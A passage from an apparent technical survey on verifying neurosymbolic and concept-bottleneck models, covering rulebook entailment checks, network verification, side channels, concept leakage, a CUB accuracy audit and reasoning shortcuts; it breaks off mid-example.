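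Checking may not always be this easy, because entailment in propositional logic, the kind used here, is a co-NP-complete problem. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. CMR's rulebooks are usually far from the worst case, because each rule is a plain conjunction. To check "wavy hair only if not bald", a program can look for "not bald" in each rule. Hard cases arise when the property being checked is complicated, or when rules feed into further rules. A concept that holds when neither A nor B does is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates, so a hierarchy of rules can be as hard to check as any circuit.

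### Where the properties come from

Someone has to specify what a checker should check. For safety-critical systems, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* assigns this task to designers and domain experts. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) lists formulating the safety specification and getting a network to satisfy it as two difficulties in verifying neural networks.

Some gaps come from the vocabulary, since a property can only use concepts that the model has. If the driving model has no concept for ambulances, nobody can write "give way to ambulances" as a property of its rulebook. People also leave out exceptions that seem too obvious to state. A property can also be so weak that a useless model satisfies it. For example, a car that never stops satisfies "stop only if pedestrian or red light".

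*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps to people's goals, which are often vague, dependent on context and partly unconscious. In its proposed method, an expert states goals and principles in ordinary language and a language model drafts the rules. For the goal "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road", the model might propose that the driver applies emergency braking. The model merges overlapping proposals, translates the remaining ones into logic and adds a short explanation of each translation, which a person can compare with the original wording. A second program then admits a rule to the system only if it uses valid terms, does not contradict existing rules and preserves stated safety requirements.

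This helps with drafting, but the checks are weaker than they look. The language model, not the solver, judges whether the rules are sufficient for the goal. It does so in ordinary language because Rehan and colleagues found that it reasons better that way. If the language model overlooks a condition, the solver receives rules that are consistent but incomplete. Rehan and colleagues have tried the approach on two driving scenarios as a proof of concept.

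### Conflicts and missing rules

Some faults show up without anyone writing a property. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying hundreds of handwritten rules. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. It tabulated the possible combinations of conditions, together with the conclusion that the rules gave for each. The table exposed four kinds of fault:

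- conflict, where two rules apply to the same situation and give incompatible conclusions
- redundancy, where two rules apply to the same situation and give the same conclusion
- subsumption, where one rule repeats another's conclusion but adds conditions that make no difference
- missing rules, where no rule covers a situation that needs a conclusion

Suppose a simple driving system applies every rule whose conditions hold, and has the rules "stop if pedestrian", "stop if red light" and "go if green light". The three concepts give eight combinations, three of which produce both "stop" and "go". Two of these need a light that is red and green at once, but the third, a pedestrian on the road while the light is green, is a real conflict. One combination, no pedestrian and no light, has no rule, although it is the normal situation on most of the road network. An expert still has to review the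 results, because the program has no information about which combinations occur in reality. In the restaurant model, the same check would flag reviews that satisfy both a rule for "positive" and a rule for "negative".

Such checks are most useful when rules change. Rehan and colleagues describe how small revisions to large expert systems could force changes to many interdependent rules, until keeping track of them became a bottleneck. A program can repeat the whole check after every edit.

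A rulebook can pass all of these checks and still be dangerous. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a program that learned readable rules produced this one: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

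The rule accurately described the data. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

People who knew medicine found this problem by reading the rule. A check for conflicts or gaps would have missed it, because the rule contradicted nothing. Testing on held-out patients would have supported the rule, since those patients had received the same care. An entailment check would have caught the problem only if someone had first written the property "asthma never lowers the predicted risk", and anyone who thinks to write that already suspects the problem.

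The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because, although they could have corrected the asthma problem, the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could read. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. This time an expert could see the pattern and edit or remove it.

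### Carrying the proof into the neural network

All the proofs so far start from concepts that the encoder has already scored. Ideally, a proof would cover the images themselves and show, for example, that the car brakes whenever a stop sign is in view. Xie and colleagues explain that nobody can write that property directly, because it would have to define every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who could do that would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

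One solution is to use a second neural network, called a specification network, in place of the definition of a stop sign. The property becomes "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must decelerate". The verifier turns each neuron of both networks into an equation that gives its output in terms of the neurons before it. A solver then searches for an image that satisfies all the equations but violates the property.

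A successful proof shows that the two networks agree in the required way on every possible image. The property still holds even if both fail to recognise a stop sign covered in snow. To make shared errors less likely, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could provide reference specification networks.

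Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using networks with at most 35 neurons in each hidden layer and traffic-sign images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. One property required the network under test to agree with a specification network that recognised a single class of digit or sign. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied it, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of the images. The digit networks failed every check of this property except one that ran out of time. The solver also found counterexamples to two further properties for all the networks. Nobody had trained the networks to satisfy these properties, so the failures count less against them. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes another limitation, which is that the method does not measure how badly a network violates a property.

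Verifying larger networks requires a more modest property and an approximate method. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) verifies robustness, which means that no small change to a given image can alter the result. The systems it covers combine neural networks with probabilistic logic, where each concept has a probability. Small changes to the image let each probability vary within a range, and the lowest and highest results occur when every probability is at one end of its range. With n probabilities, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to try. For each one, the checker must also compute the probability of the logical formula, which is itself a hard problem. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact task is NP^#P-hard, so it is believed to be even harder than the problem the SAT solver handles.

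Their alternative is to compute, for each neuron and each step of the logic, an interval that is guaranteed to contain its value for every slightly changed version of the image. The intervals may be wider than necessary, so the method can fail to prove something true, but it never proves anything false. It is also fast, taking about 0.09 seconds per image for a driving system with two six-layer networks and images of 240 by 320 pixels. Marabou, an exact solver that Xie and colleagues also used, needed 314 seconds per image to verify a digit classifier without any logic.

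In that system, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule states that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The rule does not compute the decision here, as it would in CMR. It only tests whether the two networks are consistent with each other. Manginas and colleagues measured the share of test images for which they could prove that the system would go on satisfying the rule:

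| Largest change to any pixel value | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, then 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary digital image can record. The method therefore proves nothing about changes large enough for a camera to record, including those caused by rain or a dirty lens. The zero in the last row may be due to intervals that are too wide, so it does not show that the networks fail. On the addition of two digits, the method verified far more cases, 90.60%, at the same size of change. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks with verification in mind would substantially increase the size of the changes the method can handle.

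Proofs can establish more when the network receives a few measured quantities instead of an image. *BehaVerify* (2026) is a tool for verifying behaviour trees, the branching plans that robots use to choose their next action. Some branches can use a neural network. In the mode used for its experiments, the tool runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table, so the later proof is exact. This requires whole-number inputs with a limited range. Five inputs with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, which is manageable, but a small colour photograph has far too many to run.

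Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, proved a property that covers an unlimited time. Their neural network sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. They aimed to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a toxic limit, however many doses the patient receives. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and five inputs: this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

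Solvers for neural networks cannot prove properties over unlimited time, so Sirman and colleagues split the problem. The solver Marabou checks that adding the peak effect of a single new dose to the current concentration keeps the total within the limit, whatever that concentration is. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then extends this to any number of doses. By the time of each new dose, the effect of the earlier ones has passed its peak and can only decline, so a patient who was safe before the dose stays safe after it.

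The proof depends on a simplified model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. More seriously, the property covers overdoses but not doses that are too small. A network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would pass, leaving the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues built their network only to show that such a proof is possible, so they did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

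## Whether the displayed logic accounts for the output

The proofs about rulebooks and the step-by-step reading of traces both assume that the displayed rule and concepts produced the output. This assumption can be false even when every line of the trace is correct. The network that selects the rule may already have determined the answer, other information may have bypassed the concepts and reached the output, or the concept scores may contain information beyond the concepts they name.

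### A selector that decides alone

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is a universal binary classifier. For any yes-or-no task that a neural network can learn, there is a CMR model that gives the same answers, whatever concepts it has. They count this as an advantage, since an ordinary concept bottleneck model cannot be more accurate than its concepts allow. But the proof needs only three rules, and none of them is informative about the task. For the driving model they would be:

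1. Stop.
2. Stop if there is a pedestrian, a red light and a green light.
3. Stop if there is no pedestrian, no red light and no green light.

Suppose the selector, which receives the raw image, has computed that the answer should be "stop". It picks rule 1, which has no conditions and therefore always holds. If the answer should be "go", it picks a rule that fails. Rule 2 fails whenever at least one concept is false, and rule 3 fails when all three are true, so a failing rule is always available. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any image, so the rules do not constrain the output.

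For a pedestrian on an empty road, such a trace could read "pedestrian: true, red light: false, green light: false", then rule 2, then "conditions not met, so go". An engineer who checks it will find every step correct, even though the car drives at the pedestrian. Debot and colleagues concede that with these three rules the selector becomes merely a proxy for the output.

The theorem shows that the design permits this behavior, not that trained models exhibit it. A rule with no conditions is easy to spot in a rulebook, but less conspicuous rules can have the same effect. If the rules are "stop if cloudy" and "stop if not cloudy", exactly one holds in any weather, so the selector can produce either answer by picking the rule that holds or the one that fails. Only a condition that all the rules share restricts the selector. If both rules also require a red light, the selector cannot stop the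 car without one, but it still determines whether the car stops at a red light.

### Rules that resemble their cases

Debot and colleagues reply that training can steer CMR away from empty rules. When the correct output is "yes", the training objective multiplies in a factor for each concept. The factor is 1 if the rule's condition matches the concept's value in that example, 0.5 if the rule leaves the concept out, and 0 if the rule contradicts it. For an image with a red light and neither of the other two concepts, the empty rule "stop" scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. "Stop if red light" scores 0.25, and the rule that describes all three concepts correctly scores 1. With twelve concepts, the empty rule would score about 0.0002. Debot and colleagues want each rule to describe a typical case, drawing on a theory from cognitive science that people understand categories through typical examples.

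This is a real incentive against the rulebook in the proof, but it has three weaknesses.

It can produce empty rules itself. Suppose the designer allows only one rule for "stop", and some training images show only a pedestrian while others show only a red light. Any condition on either concept would contradict some of the images and score 0, so the best rule leaves both out. This may be how the restaurant-review model got a rule for "positive" with no conditions.

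The incentive also rewards resemblance rather than relevance, so a rule about red lights can end up including the weather. It does not restrict how the selector reaches a "no".

Trained CMR models appear to rely on the selector, judging by their accuracy. In digit addition without concepts for 0 and 1, CMR was 17 points more accurate than the decision tree. Its rules use the same concepts as the tree, so most of that difference must come from the selector. On celebrity faces, Debot and colleagues removed concepts step by step and found that CMR's accuracy stayed high however few were left, while the accuracy of models with a true bottleneck fell sharply. They rightly present this as robustness to incomplete concepts, but the displayed rule can account for less of the decision as concepts are removed.

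### Side channels

A rule selector that sees the raw image is a side channel, since it carries information to the output without passing it through the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe many designs with one formula:

y = f(c, z)

where c stands for the concepts and z for whatever else the task predictor receives from the input. In a concept residual model, z is a set of unnamed numbers that sits beside the concepts. In a concept embedding model it consists of the concept vectors. In CMR it is the choice of rule, and in DCR it is the rule that the network has just generated.

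Debot and Marra count a readable rule from DCR as a side channel because DCR could often have generated other rules with the same output, and a reader cannot tell why it generated the one shown. One alternative is a rule with no conditions, and if DCR generates that, the network alone has made the decision.

When people call a model readable, they may mean that its calculation is simple enough to follow or that a person can understand all its inputs. A linear formula is easy to follow, but following it is of no use if nearly all its weight falls on one unnamed number that already encodes the answer. A neural network that receives only concepts has understandable inputs but a calculation that is hard to follow.

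A model may use a side channel even if its concepts contain everything the task requires. Suppose the output should be true when exactly one of two concepts is true. No linear formula over the two concepts can compute this, but if the side channel supplies "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", a linear formula can add them. The more restricted and readable the formula is, the more it depends on the side channel, so making the formula easier to read can move computation into a part of the model that nobody can read.

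To measure this dependence, Debot and Marra run a model twice on each input, once normally and once with z fixed to the same value for every input, so that only the concepts can affect the second output. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two outputs match. For CMR, the second run can apply every rule at once and output "yes" if any of them holds. In the driving model with the rules "stop if pedestrian" and "stop if red light", this is the intended traffic rule, so the runs disagree only when the selector overrode a rule that held. With the three rules from the proof, the second run always outputs "stop", so the model scores 20% if the normal run outputs "stop" on 20% of images.

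The score is an estimate from a sample. In an example, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs. This interval is too narrow, because the formula they use gives about 56% to 64%.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on digit addition and celebrity faces. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even where a design could have solved digit addition from the digits alone. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs reduced this reliance, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. On the task of judging whether a celebrity is young, a linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the model's largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers before the penalty was added, and to concepts such as grey hair afterward.

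CMR did badly on digit addition in this comparison. Its accurate versions depended almost entirely on the selector, and the versions that did not were inaccurate. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree, CMR became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the selector, so the problem was how it had learned its rules, not the rule format. However, they had switched off the training term that favours rules resembling their cases, so this does not test the reply by Debot and colleagues.

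A high score can also mislead. If the correct answer is "go" for 95% of the images, two runs that nearly always answer "go" will agree on most images, whatever their reasons. And the score detects only information that bypasses the concepts. Debot and Marra used hard concepts throughout because closing the side channel achieves little if the concept scores can carry the same information.

### One score with two messages

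Koh and colleagues' bottleneck has no side channel, since the output depends on the image "entirely through the bottleneck". But this restriction doesn't limit how much information a score can contain, and a number between 0 and 1 can encode more than the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose a car should stop for a pedestrian or an ambulance, but its model has only one concept, "pedestrian". The four possible situations are equally common, and training has produced these scores:

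| Pedestrian | Ambulance | Score for "pedestrian" | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | Go |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Stop |

At a threshold of 0.5, the "pedestrian" concept is 100% accurate. A task predictor that stops the car at any score above 0.25 is also right every time, but only because the score also encodes whether there is an ambulance. When there is no pedestrian, the score is 0.4 if there is an ambulance and 0.1 if there is not. An engineer who reads "pedestrian: 0.4, so stop" will probably take it for sensible caution about a shape that might be a person.

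Researchers describe such leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct output. Espinosa Zarlenga gives conditions for two forms of leakage, which match the distinction that Parisini and colleagues drew in 2025:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score for concept i reveals more about the output than the concept itself does.
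- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score for concept i reveals more about another concept j than the true value of i does.

In the example, "stop" is correct in three of four cases, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Knowing whether there is a pedestrian determines the output in two cases and leaves even odds, or one bit of uncertainty, in the other two. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(C; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The score determines the output in all four cases, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 0.811 bits. The task leakage is the difference, 0.5 bits.

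The same model could also have a second concept, "ambulance". Pedestrians and ambulances are independent here, so knowing whether one is present doesn't help predict the other. But in half of all cases, the pedestrian score is enough to tell whether there is an ambulance, so the inter-concept leakage is 0.5 bits.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide task leakage by the total uncertainty about the output, which makes tasks easier to compare. The pedestrian score would get 0.5 / 0.811, or about 0.62. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead uses I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the scores add about the output when the true concepts are already known. This is also 0.5 bits in the pedestrian example. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the same formula, but with the model's own hard concepts in place of the true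 ones.

### How leakage arises

Leakage can occur even when the concepts and the task are trained separately. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were false for every image. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, although concepts that are always false should allow only guessing, at 50%.

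A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the score also happens to help separate odd digits from even ones. A later experiment in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

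Joint training makes leakage worse when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent concepts in which the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. A network given the true values of two concepts reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.875. A jointly trained model with soft scores for the same two concepts reached 0.999 because those scores also contained information about the third. Each score could predict the missing concept with an area of about 0.75.

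Parisini and colleagues name several main causes of leakage, including an incomplete concept set, concept representations with too much capacity, too little training on the concept labels, and a task predictor of the wrong form for the task. Moreau and colleagues found that poorly detected concepts leaked more than well-detected ones in a jointly trained model that classified news articles, and that the two forms of leakage tended to occur together.

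Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't show up in the model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a score for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". The paper proposes taking the concepts least correlated with the output and comparing how well their true values and the model's scores predict that output. If the scores predict it much better, they contain information other than the concept.

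However, low measured leakage does not show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with by far the lowest task leakage scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Its leakage was so low because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores did not need to carry extra information. Anyone who checks for leakage therefore also has to check for side channels.

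### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to trace a model's accuracy back to its concepts, in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They first compared the majority-vote labels for each species, on which most researchers train, with the original annotations of each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that annotators were most certain about raised agreement to about 84%, so careless guesses explain little of the disagreement. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had seen a feature that the species label marked as absent.

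High concept accuracy therefore does not show that an encoder reports only what is visible in each photograph. An encoder that did so would agree with the species labels about 82% of the time, but the models in the audit reached about 95%. To do that, an encoder has to predict features that are typical of the species but hidden in the picture, so it must be recognising the species in some other way. A model that identified the species first and then looked up its concepts in a table would score 100%.

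Saralajew and colleagues next tested how much the concepts can contribute to identifying the species. They trained several classifiers on the per-image annotations alone, and the best identified 37.5% of species correctly. Reported accuracies for concept-based models are commonly 70% or more.

Saralajew and colleagues stress that the 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper bound. A single crowdworker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no label cannot show whether a wing is slightly or strongly striped. A model could legitimately pick up such details and do better. But the gap of 30 or 40 points is large enough to raise the question of where it comes from.

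Some models bypass their concept scores, which is one reason the displayed logic may not account for the output. Saralajew and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to name the species from a model's concept scores, and compared its accuracy with the model's own. All figures are percentages of species identified correctly.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own output | Probe on scores | Probe on hard concepts |
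|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | By species | 76.91 | 69.68 | 69.54 |
| Concept bottleneck model | By species | 72.64 | 69.03 | 68.45 |
| Concept embedding model | Per image | 67.52 | 52.21 | 38.76 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Per image | 58.20 | 57.16 | 52.06 |

With per-image labels, the concept embedding model's accuracy drops 15 points when the classifier is given only the scores that a person would read. A linear probe on the model's internal vectors recovers the full accuracy, 68.56%, so the drop comes from information that the vectors contain and the scores lack, not from the weakness of a linear probe. The bottleneck model has smaller gaps, but this may only be because its task predictor was trained jointly with the encoder and the probe was not.

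The last column suggests that thresholds do not reliably stop leakage. When concepts are labeled by species, converting the scores to true or false lowers accuracy by less than one point. The pattern of 112 true-or-false values still identifies most species, because the encoder was trained to produce the same pattern for every bird of a species.

The scores themselves must therefore contain a lot of information about the species, and Saralajew and colleagues looked for its source. They trained encoders that differed in how much of the photograph each concept score could draw on, from the whole image down to a patch of 9 by 9 pixels. The patch could lie anywhere in the image, but nothing outside it could affect the score. A linear probe on the scores then named the species:

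| Each score draws on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.79 | 72.11 |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.35 | 42.82 |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.03 | 32.04 |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.21 | 15.92 |

Limiting the encoder to patches of 33 by 33 pixels cuts species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy that the concept annotations support. Most of the usual models' extra accuracy thus seems to come from context outside any one patch. A score named "curved beak" can draw on plumage, posture or background. When Saralajew and colleagues let the patch-based encoder learn from the species labels too, the scores became better predictors of species, raising species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but less accurate about the concepts themselves, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

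Some of the fall in accuracy reflects poorer concept detection, because small patches also make it harder to see shapes and patterns that a person would count as part of the concept. The figures therefore don't show exactly how much of the accuracy came from legitimate and illegitimate sources. Saralajew and colleagues add that the encoders differ in more than patch size, and that they studied a single dataset. The closeness of 43% to 37.5% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. The patch-based scores relied heavily on the bird's head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail.

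In the last test, occlusion, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.437, which was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average fall was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area. The two models are not directly comparable because the scales and test cases differ. But blurring the part changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so a person comparing its traces before and after could see a different species predicted from nearly the same concept scores.

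The patch-based model's concept scores depended on the image, but often on the wrong part of it. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that in most real applications it is a mistake to treat leakage as a defect to remove, as most researchers do. A concept set is complete if the image adds no information about the output once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0 in the notation above, with X for the image. Complete sets are rare, partly because nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Concepts from language models have not solved the problem, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a clearer explanation.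 The model therefore needs the information that the concepts leave out, and the designer should control how it gets that information.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The leaked information must make up for what the concepts lack, and each concept's own information must stay in a known, separate place, so that a person can change the concept without destroying the leaked information. A training term encourages both by penalising wrong outputs when all the concepts are set to their true values, so the model learns to use correct concepts and take only the remainder from elsewhere.

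Leakage can make a model impossible to correct, but it does not have to. On a version of CUB cut down to 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid model that had 500 additional unnamed units with an independently trained bottleneck model. The hybrid identified 73.31% of species correctly, and the bottleneck model 47.61%. The hybrid's concepts were about as accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve of 93.65% against 93.90%, and it responded well to corrections. Other leaky models hardly responded to corrections until they were given the same training term as the hybrid.

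Because both models used linear formulas, Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid's five were also among the bottleneck model's five. Two bottleneck models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the special training term, the hybrid's overlap fell to 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid should not be considered interpretable if the bottleneck model is. Critics who call leaky models uninterpretable rarely give a testable definition of the word.

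This is a convincing argument about which model to use. A model that names three quarters of the birds, shows reasonable concepts and improves when a person corrects it is more useful than one that names fewer than half. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage is benign. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

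The purpose of inspection is to reconstruct why the model gave a particular output. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user of a leaky model cannot fully do this, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete concept set, leaky or not. This reply does not distinguish why a bird is a crow from why the model answered "crow". An incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain why the bird is a crow, whatever the model does. But if a model uses only hard concepts and a readable formula, its concepts fully explain why it answered "crow", even when that answer is wrong, because no other input affected it. The user may still be misled about what those concepts respond to in the photograph.

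Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this. Without leakage, the model will recommend the wrong treatment for some patients, but a doctor who reads the trace can see that it did not account for metastases. With leakage, it may get more of these patients right by encoding signs of metastases in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who reads "high grade, so treat aggressively" is then given the wrong reason for the recommendation and cannot tell that it is wrong.

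Even with the overlap in weights, the displayed concepts may not account for the hybrid's output. Its largest weights mostly belong to concepts, but 500 small contributions can still add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter more of the photographs than the bottleneck model, and the unnamed units are the most likely source of the difference. For those birds, a list of the five most important concepts would look familiar but omit what decided the answer.

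Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition does help with inspection, though. If the extra information sits in separate units, a designer can hold those units at a fixed value and recompute the output, much as Debot and Marra do for whole datasets. The trace can then show both outputs. If they match, the displayed concepts were enough for this output, provided that the concept scores contain no leakage. If they differ, the person inspecting the trace knows that unnamed information changed the output, but not what that information was.

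## Whether concepts mean what their names say

A trace can mislead an engineer even when the model has no side channels and all its concepts are hard, so that the output depends only on a few true-or-false values and a rule she can read. The rule does not ensure that the encoder's "red light" concept responds to red lights. Researchers call the link between a concept in the model and the thing its name refers to the concept's grounding. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still gives correct outputs. Shortcuts appeared in some of the earliest neuro-symbolic systems, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed them systematically.

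### Pedestrians taken for red lights

Suppose the driving model learned its concepts from images labelled only "stop" or "go", and its encoder swaps "pedestrian" and "red light". The table shows the results under two rules. The ordinary rule stops the car for either one. The second rule, for ambulances, lets them pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

| In the image | Concepts in the trace | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
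|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Under the ordinary rule, every output is correct. The rule uses only these two concepts, so the four rows cover every case. Therefore, no test that compares outputs can distinguish this model from a correctly grounded one, however many images it uses. More training data of the same kind does not help. Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts can persist even if the data are complete and free of errors and the rule is correct.

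The trace, however, is false in the second and third rows. When a woman steps onto the road, the trace is "red light: true, so stop". The car is right to stop, but there is no red light. If a manufacturer then reuses the encoder in an ambulance, the same mistake becomes dangerous, because in an emergency the ambulance waits at a red light on an empty crossing and drives at the pedestrian.

Someone who compares traces with photographs could notice the swap only in images that show one of the two things without the other. People often cross while the cars have a red light, and the trace is correct in those scenes.

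Instead of swapping the two concepts, the encoder could merge them, predicting a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian and never predicting a pedestrian. Under the ordinary rule, the outputs would again all be correct.

### Errors, leakage and shortcuts

An encoder makes an ordinary concept error when it misses a pedestrian in dark clothes. Unless a red light makes the car stop anyway, the car wrongly keeps going, and training on that wrong output corrects the encoder. More data therefore tends to reduce such errors. In a shortcut, the wrong concept produces the right output, so training does not correct it.

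Leakage is a different problem because a leaky concept can still be correct. In the earlier example, the "pedestrian" score also revealed whether there was an ambulance, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it was correct about pedestrians in every image. The swapped encoder gets the concept itself wrong, even with no hidden information in its scores. If pedestrians and red lights are equally common, the formula for task leakage gives zero, since the swapped "red light" is exactly as informative about stopping as the real one. The formula for inter-concept leakage would detect the swap, because "red light" now reveals everything about pedestrians. But computing it requires concept labels, which are enough to see the swap directly.

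### Digits that add up

In digit addition, a few training examples can allow many wrong groundings. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 labeled with the sum 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 labeled with the sum 5. The encoder reads each image separately.

| Image shows | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
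| 5 | 5 | 6 |

The shortcut turns the two examples into 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both outputs are correct although every digit is wrong. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 digit assignments fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

Two more training examples are enough to remove all 59. If one is a pair of 5s with the sum 10, the encoder has to read a 5 as 5, and the first of the original examples then forces it to read a 4 as 4. If the other is a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, the encoder also has to read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2.

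Training the model on a second task that uses the same digits can also reduce the ambiguity. If the model must predict both the sum and whether the first digit is larger, the shortcut in the table fails, because it reads the 3 and the 2 as 1 and 4. But a model that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both tasks right. Training on the sum and the product leaves four assignments, because both give the same result in either order and the encoder can still swap 2 with 3, 4 with 5, or both. Marconato and colleagues recommend this combination and mistakenly write that it leaves only the intended reading. Adding the comparison as a third task does leave only that reading, since the sum and the product determine which two digits are present and the comparison determines their order.

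### Eight ways to read four symbols

In a small example from Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, there are four symbols, here called A, B, C and D, which stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. A model knows only that each symbol has a different number and that

A + D = 3 and B + C = 3.

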